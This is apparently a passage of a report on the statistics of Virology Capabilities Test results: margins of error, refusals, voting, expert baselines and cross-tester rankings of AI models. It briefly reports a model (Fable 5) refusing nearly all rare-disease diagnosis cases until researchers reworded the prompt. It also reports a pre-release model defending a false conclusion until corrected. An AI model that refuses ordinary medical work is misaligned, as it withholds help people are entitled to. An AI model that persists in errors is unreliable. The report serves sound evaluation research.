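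If the output limit cut off a model's answers to 5% of the questions, and the model would have got half of them right, its score would be 2.5 points too low. Reflection AI counts cut-off answers as wrong on VCT, but on a DNA-design task it excluded attempts that ran out of time. Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed on that task, or 82%. Counting the two that ran out of time as failures would lower this to 77%.

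Web access helps some models more than others. On OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge about biological threats, browsing improved o3's result by 7% and made no difference to o4-mini's. On ProtocolQA, a helpful-only o3 with browsing was the only version of either model to beat the median expert.

Other software around a model may affect scores less. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% on World-Class Biology without OpenAI's Codex software, and SecureBio's main result, apparently with Codex, also rounds to 68%. SecureBio's summary does not include a VCT score with Codex.

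### Averages, majority answers and best attempts

Models can give different answers to the same question, so developers often run a test several times. They usually average the scores, which estimates how often a single reply is correct. Reflection AI pooled three runs, Meta used at least seven, and SecureBio used at least ten.

A developer can instead take the model's most common answer to each question and grade only that answer. With 32 attempts per question, this is called consensus@32. This can raise a score a lot. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time on each of 200 questions and 10% of the time on each of the other 122, and gives the same wrong answer to a question every time it gets that question wrong. Its average score would be about 47%. Its consensus@32 score would be about 61%, because the correct answer would almost always be the most common one on the 200 questions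 and almost never on the others.

The effect of voting depends on whether a model's mistakes vary. The multiple-response format allows many wrong selections, so the correct answer might be the most common one even if the model gives it only 30% of the time. But if the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the correct one, voting selects the wrong answer.

OpenAI may have scored the virology test by majority answer in 2025. That July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared companies' testing practices and listed OpenAI's multiple-choice biology questions as consensus@32, citing the o3 system card. But in the card's text, OpenAI doesn't mention voting for the virology test, and it gives its margins of error for pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. The institute may have taken the consensus label from the card's charts. If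 OpenAI did use voting, its scores from that period aren't comparable with averaged scores, even for the same questions and answer format.

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of similar methods in Google DeepMind's or Meta's reports at the time. It lists Anthropic as using pass@5 for a long-form virology test separate from VCT. Under pass@5, a model gets credit if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on every task would score 83% if the attempts are independent. Pass@5 may be a reasonable measure if a user can easily recognise the right answer, but someone without virology experience often couldn't.

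### The margin from having a limited number of questions

Think of the VCT questions as a sample of all the practical virology questions that SecureBio could have written. A different sample would have suited some models better and others worse. For one run with score p on N questions, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

The margin is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.98/√N. If two models' scores are treated as independent, their variances add, so the margin for the difference between them is √2 times as large.

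| Questions | Largest margin for one score | Largest margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 101 (original, text-only) | 9.8 points | 13.8 points |
| 107 (VCT-V2, text-only) | 9.5 points | 13.4 points |
| 279 (VCT-V2, full) | 5.9 points | 8.3 points |
| 322 (original, full) | 5.5 points | 7.7 points |
| 350 (OpenAI's early set) | 5.2 points | 7.4 points |

These maximum values are close to the actual margins for most recent models. At a score of 65%, for example, the margin on 322 questions is still 5.2 points. The 11-point gap between the two versions of Grok 4 in xAI's August 2025 card is smaller than the 13.8-point margin for 101 questions, so on these assumptions it could be due to chance.

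Okonkwo and colleagues publish an interval for every score, based on the number of questions. On a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused nearly every case at first. When the researchers reworded the prompt, it answered 104 of the refused cases and ranked the correct disease first in 39.4% of them. The 95% interval runs from 30.6% to 49.0%, about as wide as the one the formula gives for VCT's text-only subset.

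Leaving out refusals widens the margin because fewer questions remain. If a model refused 90 questions on a 100-question test and scored 50% on the other ten, the formula would give a margin of 31 points.

The formula also assumes that questions are independent, so a test with groups of related questions has a wider margin than the formula gives. For example, Reflection AI reports that the 96 questions in World-Class Biology belong to 46 scenarios.

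Developers can't ignore this kind of uncertainty, because they use VCT to judge how much practical virology a model knows in general. They could ignore it if they cared only about these 322 questions.

### Why more runs don't remove it

Averaging over R runs reduces the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't add any questions. The margin for an average is:

margin = 1.96 × √((B + W/R) / N)

B measures how much the model's success rate varies between questions, and W measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same question. Repeating the test reduces only the term that contains W.

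Suppose a model gets each of 161 questions right 90% of the time and each of another 161 right 10% of the time. Its average score is 50%, B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. The margin is 5.5 points for one run and 4.5 for ten, and no number of runs can bring it below 4.4.

A developer that looked only at the variation between runs would get a much smaller margin of error, about one point for ten runs of the same model. That margin correctly predicts how much the average would change if the developer repeated all ten runs on the same questions, but it doesn't account for the change that different questions would cause.

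### Comparing two models on the same questions

The 7.7-point margin of error for the difference between two models' scores on 322 questions is usually too wide when both models answer the same questions. Models tend to miss the same questions, so an unusually difficult set lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap between them. Okonkwo and colleagues report that on the text questions of MedXpertQA, a specialist medical test, only 13% of the questions Fable 5 missed were answered correctly by all three other models.

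Suppose model A gets 174 of the 322 questions right and model B gets 161. A is 13 questions, or 4.0 points, ahead. Questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't contribute to the gap. The margin depends mainly on how many questions only one of them got right:

margin = 1.96 × √(a + b − (a − b)² / N) / N

Here a is the number of questions that only A got right, and b is the number that only B got right.

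| Only A right | Only B right | Lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 74 | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| 33 | 20 | 4.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 7 | 4.0 points | 3.1 points |

All three rows are consistent with the same two published scores. The top row is what one would expect if the models' results were unrelated. Only in the bottom row is A's lead larger than the margin. Readers can't tell which row applies without knowing which questions each model got right. (With averages over several runs, they would need each model's success rate on every question.)

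SecureBio doesn't publish results for individual questions. It reports only overall summary statistics so that developers can't identify particular tasks and optimise their models for them. This is a good reason to withhold those results, but SecureBio could still publish the margin of error for the difference between two models, which would help readers compare them and reveal almost nothing about any one question.

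### SecureBio's "± 0.3%"

SecureBio gives the pre-release GPT-5.5 a VCT score of 52.0% "± 0.3%" without defining the "±". The 0.3 points are far too small to include the error from sampling questions. Even if the figure is one standard error, which is about half of a 95% margin, a test would need roughly 28,000 questions to reduce that error to 0.3 points, and VCT has only 322.

The 0.3 figure makes much more sense as a measure of variation between runs. If it is the standard error of the average of ten SecureBio runs, single runs would typically have differed from that average by about one percentage point, or three questions. That is plausible for a model that gives the same answer to most questions each time.

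The World-Class Biology results support this reading. SecureBio gives ± 0.6% for GPT-5.5 and ± 3.8% for GPT-5.2 Pro on the test's 96 questions, although the standard error from question sampling could be about five points for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions, but losing that many would widen a question-sampling margin by only about a tenth. Its larger figure could easily arise if SecureBio ran it fewer times or its answers varied more between runs.

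### Which developers publish a margin

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report both the uncertainty of a score and the number of runs. Meta reported both for Code World Model, and its margin of error accounts for the choice of questions. That margin, 6.2 points, is smaller than the 8.3 points the formula gives for a single run at the same score, as expected for an average over several runs.

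To calculate the margins of error for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI resampled only the attempts at each question. If a model always got the same half of the 350 questions right and the other half wrong, this method would give a margin of zero, while accounting only for the sampling of questions would give a margin of 5.2 points. OpenAI says its intervals are most likely to be too narrow when a question's success rate is close to 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI's introduction to its capability tests no longer explains any intervals.

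| Tester and model | Runs | Margin for VCT | What the margin includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Not stated | 95% intervals; no numbers in the text | Variation between attempts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Not stated | None in the text | – |
| Meta, Code World Model | At least 7 | ± 6.2 points at the 95% level | Choice of questions and variation between attempts |
| Reflection AI, Beam | 3 | None in the text | – |
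| SecureBio, pre-release GPT-5.5 | At least 10 | ± 0.3 points; level not stated | Not stated; probably variation between runs |
| xAI, Grok models | Not stated | None | – |

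## The expert baseline

Most developers that compare VCT scores with human ones use 22.1%, the average score of a group of virologists. SecureBio gave each virologist questions from their own specialties and let them search the internet. A model that scores above 22.1% has beaten the virologists' average, but the comparison doesn't show how many of them it outscored or how much it could help someone in a laboratory.

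### How SecureBio tested the virologists

Each virologist listed the methods they knew best, and SecureBio chose their questions from those areas. This was meant to measure virologists at their strongest, which should set a higher standard for models than virologists' performance across the whole field. According to AI Frontiers, none of them had helped write or review the questions they received. They answered in the same multiple-response format as the models.

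The expert group had 36 members, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's launch post leaves out how long they had for each question and what SecureBio paid them, both of which could affect the result. A virologist with ten minutes per question would have to rely mostly on memory. With an hour, the same person could read several papers, but might not make the effort if the pay was low.

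The virologists had internet access, so they could have consulted chatbots. After the benchmark was complete, SecureBio asked some participants whether they used LLMs in their work, and all of them said no. Chatbots therefore probably did little to raise the 22.1% baseline, although SecureBio did not ask about their use on the test.

"Expert" also covers a wide range of experience. SecureBio's recruits needed only a year of graduate-level research, so some may still have been doctoral students. They identified their own specialties, and some may have overrated their expertise. A group of senior researchers might have set a higher baseline.

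The virologists' average score also has a margin of error, since it comes from only 36 people. OpenAI reports that the virologist at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. If the scores followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 11 points, and the average would have a 95% margin of error of nearly four points either way. A model that scores 25% is therefore not clearly better than the average virologist, but o3's 43.8% is far outside the margin.

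### Average, median and percentile

A claim that a model "beats the experts" may mean that it outscored the virologists' average, the median virologist, or a certain share of the virologists.

The simplest comparison is between a model's score and the virologists' average, such as o3's 43.8% against 22.1%. But these scores cover different sets of questions, since o3 answered all 322 and each virologist answered only a selection.

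SecureBio says that the first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before VCT came out. SecureBio therefore doesn't attribute the models' lead over virologists to reasoning models, which arrived in the autumn of 2024.

The virologists answered different questions, so SecureBio compares the model's score with each virologist's on only the questions that virologist answered. The model's expert percentile is the share of virologists it outscored.

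| Model | Score on the full test | Expert percentile | Virologists outscored, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not stated | 53 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not stated | 67 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81 | 29 |
| o1 | 35% | 89 | 32 |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94 | 34 |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | 100 | All |

The percentiles for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 come from AI Frontiers. o1's score comes from Reed and colleagues, and the other published figures come from SecureBio. The last column shows the whole number out of 36 that matches each percentile. AI Frontiers puts o3 in the 95th percentile, which matches no whole number out of 36, so SecureBio's 94% is more likely to be right.

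Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than o1 on the full test but outscored fewer virologists. This can happen because the percentile reflects how many virologists a model outscored, regardless of the margin. Suppose four virologists each answered a set of questions, all sets being the same size. One virologist got 20% right and the other three each got 30%. Model A gets 60% on the first virologist's set and 25% on each of the others, while Model B gets 32% on every set. A has the higher average, at about 34%, but outscores only one virologist, while B outscores all four.

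The selection of questions can also change the models' order, because each question affects one comparison for every virologist SecureBio gave it to. But o1 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by only three virologists, which could easily be due to chance.

Chance has a large effect when each person answers only a few questions. If every virologist answered ten questions and had a 22% chance of getting each right, about one in 20 would get at least half right. In a group of 36, that is nearly two people. Only two virologists outscored o3, and luck could explain both results.

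An expert's score can rest on very few questions. SecureBio reports that the pre-release GPT-5.5 outscored all but one of the experts on World-Class Biology, SecureBio's open-ended test. That expert had answered only two questions, and SecureBio still lists the model in the 100th percentile.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every virologist who took the VCT, and GPT-5.5 was the second. Since no model can go above the 100th percentile, percentiles can't show whether a later model is better than either of them.

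### GPT-4o and the typical virologist

GPT-4o may score above or below the virologists, depending on the comparison. It outscored 19 of 36 virologists (53%) on matched questions, and Cai describes it as matching the median virologist. But *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue about the launch, reports that the human experts averaged 22.1% and that one frontier model failed to beat them. The newsletter doesn't name the model, but GPT-4o is a likely candidate because it has the lowest published percentile.

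The two results are compatible if GPT-4o was the exception. A few high scores can pull an average above the median. For example, if five virologists score 10%, 15%, 18%, 25% and 45%, their average is 22.6% and their median is 18%. A model that scores 20% on each virologist's questions is below the average but outscores three of the five. The difference in questions could also produce this pattern if GPT-4o did worse on parts of the full test that few virologists received.

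In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI places GPT-4o about one point above the average human, using the single-select format and a baseline of 40%. GPT-4o scored close to a typical virologist in all three comparisons.

### The published baselines

Developers have used four main values for human performance.

| Baseline | Whose score it is | Questions | Format | Developer that used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
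| 22.1% (22% or 22.0% in some cards) | Average of 36 virologists | Original VCT, matched to specialties | Multiple-response | xAI, Meta, OpenAI in May 2026 |
| 31%, rounded up from 30.8% | Virologist at the 78th percentile | Original VCT, matched to specialties | Multiple-response | OpenAI in September 2026 |
| 40% | Average human | OpenAI's early set of 350 | Single-select | OpenAI in 2025 |
| 21.1% | Experts | VCT-V2, text-only subset | Multiple-response | Reflection AI |

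Picking one answer is easier than answering in the multiple-response format, so OpenAI's higher baseline of 40% doesn't mean that it found better virologists. It is less clear where the figure comes from. Ho and Berg say that SecureBio tested its experts in the multiple-response format, so the 40% may come from a different group or an earlier round of testing. OpenAI calls it the "average human baseline" and doesn't say in the card whether these people were virologists.

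Virologists scored 21.1% on the text-only part of VCT-V2, which suggests that they don't find text questions much easier than image questions. If they did, xAI's 2025 cards would have treated them unfairly, because the company compared text-only scores with an expert average for all kinds of question. The revised subset differs from the one xAI used, but the one-point difference from the original average is well within the margin of error. The unstated answer format is therefore a bigger problem for xAI's comparison than the choice of questions.

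An "expert score" can also be something other than an average. For the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, Reflection AI uses 33% as its human reference and explains that this score is above the expert biologists' median. If a developer writes only "human experts: 33%", readers can't tell whether half the experts scored higher.

The choice of baseline matters most for weaker models. For example, a score of 28% is about six points above the average virologist's score but three points below OpenAI's 31% threshold, while GPT-6 Astra's 55.78% is far above both. According to AI Frontiers, a high baseline can also hide a risk, because some companies' thresholds for concern are so high that real virologists, who have the skills to do serious harm, might score below them.

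### Why the virologists scored so low

A virologist who scores 22.1% disagrees with the answer key on nearly four in five questions in the areas they consider their best. SecureBio had expected individual experts to do better. It explains the result as "the wisdom of the crowd", since models have learned from many specialists and a single virologist often misses the consensus.

Strict marking explains much of the experts' low score. On a question with six statements, a person who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right about 22% of the time. The average virologist may therefore have agreed with the answer key on most individual statements. Their performance looks much better when estimated per statement, although o3 is still ahead at about 87%.

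The same calculation shows how a group could do better than its members. Suppose three virologists, each right about 78% of the time, vote on every statement. The majority would be right about 87% of the time, and the group would score roughly 45%, about the same as o3. Five virologists would score just over 60%. Real virologists would gain less, because they share some training and habits and so make some of the same mistakes. Under SecureBio's explanation, models could still do better than individual experts by combining what many people know, even if they don't understand virology better than people do.

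SecureBio planned to test how real groups of experts perform on VCT when they work together, and in March 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $37,000 for the study. A group score well above 22.1% would support the explanation, because it would show that colleagues can fill gaps in each other's knowledge. If groups did no better than individuals, the answer key or the participants' effort would be a more likely cause of the low score. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's work that year but doesn't mention a result from this study.

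Errors in the answer key could also have lowered the virologists' scores. Ho and Berg note that the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus. But errors alone are unlikely to explain why o3 did so much better. If o3 and the virologists had all answered the same questions, the key would have to be wrong on at least 11% of them to close the gap of almost 22 points. Even that assumes that the virologists answered all of those questions correctly and o3 gave the same wrong answers as the key. If the models are right about the few answers they consistently dispute, correcting the key would probably widen their lead.

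Ho and Berg also argue that models can keep improving on VCT after passing the experts' low score. In its Claude 4 system card, Anthropic called VCT saturated because the model had passed the experts. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, and an error rate of 50% in the answer key would be implausible after such careful review. GPT-5.5's later score of 52.0% supports them, because a model would be very unlikely to match the key on more than half of the questions if half of the key's answers were random errors.

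Questions with more than one good answer are harder to detect. Laboratories use different cells, reagents and routines, so a virologist may recommend something that works well in their own laboratory but isn't what the reviewers had in mind. A model trained on many protocols would tend to give the more common advice, and would then score higher than the virologist without giving better advice. Double-blind review should have removed many such questions, but only an experiment could show whether both answers work.

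The other main doubt is whether the virologists made enough effort. Those who were tired or in a hurry would score below their ability, while fatigue would not affect a model's answers. Without knowing the time limit and pay, it is hard to say how much this lowered the virologists' scores, but only a large effect would change the result for recent models. If half of the virologists' wrong answers were due to haste, their average would otherwise have been about 61%, which is above GPT-5.5's score. If a tenth were due to haste, it would have been about 30%, still well below o3's score.

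### What outscoring virologists shows about risk

AI Frontiers argues that public models that match virologists increase the risk of a biological attack "by orders of magnitude". It reasons that the risk depends partly on how many people have the necessary skills, and that AI models could give hundreds of millions of people skills that only a few hundred virologists from top programmes have now.

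This argument assumes that a person who uses such a model gains a virologist's abilities. VCT doesn't test this, because every question describes an experiment that someone has already set up, carried out and observed closely enough to ask for help. The average virologist gets most VCT questions wrong and can still do useful laboratory work, so much of what makes a virologist capable must lie outside the test. A model can therefore outscore virologists and still lack those abilities.

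SecureBio anticipates part of this objection. It accepts that a person needs some expertise to ask such detailed questions, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can help a beginner get far enough to run into problems. VCT covers the ones that virologists think a person is most likely to fail to solve without experienced guidance. SecureBio therefore wants public models to withhold expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, such as detailed instructions for growing the most dangerous organisms. It would keep this guidance available to legitimate researchers.

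Ho and Berg think that low scores on biology benchmarks are more informative than high ones. A model that does poorly probably adds little risk, but one that does well might add a lot or almost none, because benchmarks leave out so much of the real work. They are sceptical that even a high VCT score means real help for an amateur. Mueller and Donoughe of SecureBio similarly call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question" and have made it a focus of the organisation's work for 2026.

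People using a model may do worse than the model does alone, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with access to models were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices without them. The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline, but they did worse than the models alone. A novice can leave out an important detail, fail to ask a follow-up question, or reject a correct answer.

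The most direct evidence about laboratory work comes from a randomised trial of 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The participants attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps of a viral genetics project. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

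Those percentages would match four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the difference of 1.4 points has a 95% margin of about 7.5 points, so the result is consistent with models roughly doubling the chance of finishing. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that access to a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate disadvantage and a large benefit.

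The trial is still good evidence against the strongest reading of the VCT results. By April 2025, o3 had outscored 94% of SecureBio's virologists. If models of that period had given novices anything like a virologist's practical ability, far more than one in 20 should have completed the sequence. Novices without basic laboratory skills may be unable to use good advice or notice bad advice.

Ho and Berg had warned in 2025 that a laboratory trial can overestimate the danger if its tasks are too simple or if it provides equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. They also warned that a trial can underestimate the danger if it is shorter than a real attempt or if its participants are less determined than an attacker. Hong and colleagues' results also apply only to models from mid-2025. GPT-5.5 scored about eight points higher on VCT than o3, and the trial can't show whether that improvement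 would help a novice.

SecureBio's conversations with the pre-release GPT-5.5 revealed weaknesses that a score above every virologist's may not reflect. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning two versions of the model. SecureBio found the scientific reasoning strong, and one version proposed a series of experiments that closely matched an unpublished study. But the same version sometimes misread published papers, and it defended a false conclusion until a scientist pointed out the error, which a novice would have been much less likely to catch.

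For this reason, experienced users may benefit more than novices. SecureBio judged that the model's tendency to hold back practical details probably limited its value to novices, but that it could still help experienced people identify obstacles in their research and choose a direction. Hong and colleagues' trial involved only novices, so it doesn't show how much experienced users would gain in the laboratory.

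## Comparisons made by one tester under the same conditions

VCT scores are easiest to compare when one organisation runs all the models on the same questions and marks the answers the same way. SecureBio, Reflection AI and Meta have each done this with models from several companies. Their results support some rankings between models whose scores are far apart, such as GPT-5.5 over o3, but not a ranking of the leading open models.

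### SecureBio's dashboard and its test of GPT-5.5

In June 2026 SecureBio launched a public dashboard of its test results. It covers models from nine companies over more than three years, on tests ranging from VCT to tasks in which a model uses software tools. SecureBio says it computes every score with the same standard pipeline and configurations, and that it updates the dashboard as new models and tests appear.

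The dashboard also includes a "Bio Capabilities Index", which combines results into one number using the method behind Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. The index is less useful than the VCT scores for comparing models on practical virology, because a model's index could rise when it improves at something else.

In its announcement, SecureBio gives no VCT scores and doesn't explain how the dashboard treats refusals. Other publications contain scores on the full original test, all in the multiple-response format. The o1 score comes from Reed and colleagues, and the others come from SecureBio's posts.

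| Model | VCT score | Points behind GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | – |
| o3 | 43.8% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 14.4 |
| o1 | 35% | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 18.4 |

On 322 questions, a lead of more than 7.7 points exceeds the margin of error even if the two models' results are unrelated, so GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead of the other four. The 6.2-point lead of o3 over Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to judge. It exceeds the margin if the number of questions that exactly one of the two models got right is about 105 or lower. Unrelated results would give about 156 such questions, but models tend to miss the same questions, so o3's lead may well be real.

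In April 2026, SecureBio measured GPT-5.5's VCT score at 52.0%, averaged over at least ten runs with content filters off. This was the highest score SecureBio had measured up to then. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only earlier model to outscore every expert, must have scored lower, but SecureBio gives its score only in a chart, so the size of GPT-5.5's lead is unclear. SecureBio later reported a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is too close to 52.0% to rank the two models.

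Refusals probably had little effect on these VCT results. GPT-5.5 refused no questions. SecureBio fades the chart points of models with many refusals, and it explains this under the charts for three other knowledge tests but not under the VCT charts, so most likely no model refused more than a quarter of the VCT questions.

On World-Class Biology, by contrast, the ranking depends on whether refusals count as wrong answers. SecureBio calls GPT-5.5's 53.2% the second-highest score, yet lists three models with higher refusal-corrected scores: GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.2%). Each of these three refused about 16% of the test, so counting refusals as wrong would lower their scores to about 53%, 48% and 47%. GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9%. If its 53.2% is also refusal-corrected, its score would fall to about 51% and rank second, so both of SecureBio's statements can be correct.

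### Conditions that the tester doesn't control

Even when a tester uses the same settings for every model, the test conditions can differ because the developer controls part of the system. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 without OpenAI's content filters, while its results for GPT-5.4 included refusals by the filters. This difference affected BioTIER, SecureBio's test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer harmless ones. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the dangerous requests than GPT-5.4, but SecureBio drew no conclusion about which would refuse more accurately in ordinary use.

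Filters can also change while a model keeps its name. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that some models' scores changed from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that companies were modifying their safeguards. Such a change could also affect a VCT score if a filter blocked some of the questions. Testers should give the date of a run and say whether filters were on. The date matters less for open-weight models, since a tester can download one and run the same copy later.

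OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had retrained the way an attacker might. On a range of biosecurity tasks, it generally did better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 but was less reliable and thorough than o3. The conditions were uneven because R1-0528 had not been retrained. The software that let R1-0528 browse the web also added some uncertainty to its results.

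OpenAI then ran its own comparisons and found that two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss-120b. It doesn't say whether any of these tests included VCT. Published VCT scores also put gpt-oss-120b (40.7%, from Meta) below o3 (43.8%, from SecureBio), but the scores cover different question sets and are too close to confirm the ranking.

### Reflection AI's comparison of 13 open models

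Reflection AI compared its own model, Beam, with 12 other open models on the 107 text-only questions of VCT-V2. It ran each model three times in the multiple-response format, for a total of 321 answers per model. The table lists the six highest scores that Reflection AI states in writing, with the corresponding number of correct answers.

| Model | VCT-V2 score, text-only | Correct answers out of 321 |
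|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | 181 |
| Inkling 1T | 55.5% | 178 |
| Beam | 52% | 167 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 167 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 162 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.5% | 162 |

None of these gaps clearly exceeds the margin of error. The widest, between GLM-5.2 and the two Kimi models, is 19 answers over three runs, or about six questions per run. In a single run, a six-question lead would exceed the margin only if Kimi K3 got at most one question right that GLM-5.2 missed. If GLM-5.2 got 14 questions right that Kimi K3 missed, and Kimi K3 got 8 right that GLM-5.2 missed, the margin would be 8.5 points, compared with a lead of about six. Averaging three runs lowers the margin, but probably not enough to rank GLM-5.2 above Kimi K3.

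The gap between Beam and Kimi K3 is five answers out of 321. Reflection AI accurately describes Beam as one of the highest-performing models on VCT. Beam's third place is much less informative, because it could have come first or sixth with a few different questions. All six models in the table scored far above the experts' 21.1%. The other seven, including GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, scored below 52%.

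A model's rank also varies between biology tests. Reflection AI ranked Beam first on the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test and eighth on both the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and World-Class Biology. On the pathogens test, one percentage point, or one question per run, separated the top five models.

Kimi K3 scored 59.3% on the molecular biology test, and Beam scored 48.5%. The 10.8-point difference exceeds 9.8 points, the largest possible margin of error for a difference on the test's 200 questions. Kimi K3 is therefore clearly better than Beam at molecular biology troubleshooting, although it scored slightly lower on VCT.

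Reflection AI had an interest in the outcome because it was ranking its own model. A developer usually knows which prompts and settings suit its model, and may notice a fault in its own model's answers sooner than in a competitor's. Reflection AI reduced this advantage by running each model with its recommended sampling settings (which control how random the word choice is), the highest available reasoning effort and the same output limit. It also applied its correction for misread answers to every model.

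Reflection AI argued that Beam could be released because it added no material risk to the open models already available. This argument is stronger if those models score as well as Beam, so Reflection AI's interest wasn't simply in a high score for Beam. Beam tied for third place on VCT, which leaves little room for suspicion that Reflection AI held its score down. Because the models are open, another organisation with access to VCT-V2 could repeat the comparison.

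Reflection AI also compared Beam and Kimi K3 in a trial with 20 people who had no background in science or engineering. Each spent five hours writing a plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from one of the two models. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, although Beam had scored slightly higher on VCT. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56. Neither the trial nor the VCT result is strong enough to rank the two models.

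### Meta's comparison and the choice of settings

Meta gave a margin of error for each of the four models it tested on the 101 text-only questions. Readers can estimate the margin for the difference between two models' scores by adding the squares of their margins and taking the square root of the sum.

| Model compared with gpt-oss-120b | Lead of gpt-oss-120b | Approximate 95% margin for the lead |
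|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.4 points | 11.1 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | 15.0 points | 11.5 points |
| Code World Model | 16.9 points | 10.4 points |

All three leads exceed the margin of error, and the true margins are probably smaller because the models answered the same questions. A test of about 100 questions can therefore rank models when the gap between their scores is large enough.

Meta also included its own model, Code World Model, in the comparison, and its search for the best system prompt could have favoured that model. Meta chose to use no system prompt, which raised Code World Model's VCT score from 21.8% with its default prompt to 24.0%. The other three models also ran without a system prompt, and Code World Model still scored lowest.

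The three testers seem to mean different things by "the same conditions". SecureBio refers to identical configurations, while Meta and Reflection AI use the settings that each developer recommends. For example, Meta set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0 for Llama 4 Maverick and 1.0 for gpt-oss-120b. Identical settings could handicap a model that its developer tuned for different ones. Recommended settings avoid this, but they let developers choose part of how their models are tested.

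Testing two models under the same conditions can't distinguish them if most of the questions no longer do so. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this problem using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks are no longer informative, though others still distinguish between models. They also found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk.

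If the same is true of VCT, reporting scores on only the informative questions would make gaps look larger but no more certain. Suppose two models get the same result on 200 of the 322 questions, and one answers 13 more of the other 122 correctly. Its lead is 4.0 percentage points on the full test and 10.7 on the 122 questions. Both figures come from the same answers, so the evidence for the lead is equally strong. Telling the two models apart more reliably would require new questions of suitable difficulty.

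### Developers' scores beside independent ones

Only a few models, all from OpenAI, have published VCT scores from both the developer and an independent tester. In the table, OpenAI's scores are for single-select answers to its early set of 350 questions, while the independent scores are for multiple-response answers to the released test.

| Model | OpenAI's score | Independent score | Difference |
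|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% (calculated from OpenAI's cards) | 19% | 22 points |
| o1 | 59% | 35% | 24 points |
| o3 | 59% | 43.8% | 15 points |

The models' order is partly the same in OpenAI's tests and the independent ones. GPT-4o is last in both, 18 points behind o1 in OpenAI's tests and 16 behind in the independent ones. But o1 and o3 are level in OpenAI's tests and about nine points apart in the independent ones.

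The 19% for GPT-4o comes from TakeOverBench. TakeOverBench's figures for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match SecureBio's after rounding, so its GPT-4o figure probably also comes from the tests SecureBio and its partners ran for the launch. The 19% supports the guess that GPT-4o was the one model that did not beat the virologists' average of 22.1%.

The source of some of TakeOverBench's other figures is unclear. TakeOverBench cites the April 2025 paper that introduced VCT for its whole list, but the list includes three models released months later: Claude Opus 4.1 (43%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (40%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (48%). These scores may be Anthropic's own. If so, Claude Opus 4.5's four-point lead over o3 on the list comes from combining two testers' results. Even if Anthropic used the same questions and format as SecureBio, four points would be too little to rank the two models with confidence.

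The table covers only OpenAI models, so it can't show whether rankings between companies hold when one tester runs the models under the same conditions. Checking that would require both developer-reported and independent scores for models from at least two developers. Google DeepMind and SecureBio have both tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google DeepMind used the easier format and the early questions. There are no independent Grok scores here, since the 61% that LLM Stats lists for Grok 4.1 Thinking is the figure xAI published. Beam and Code World Model also have only their developers' scores.

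### How far benchmarks make laboratories comparable

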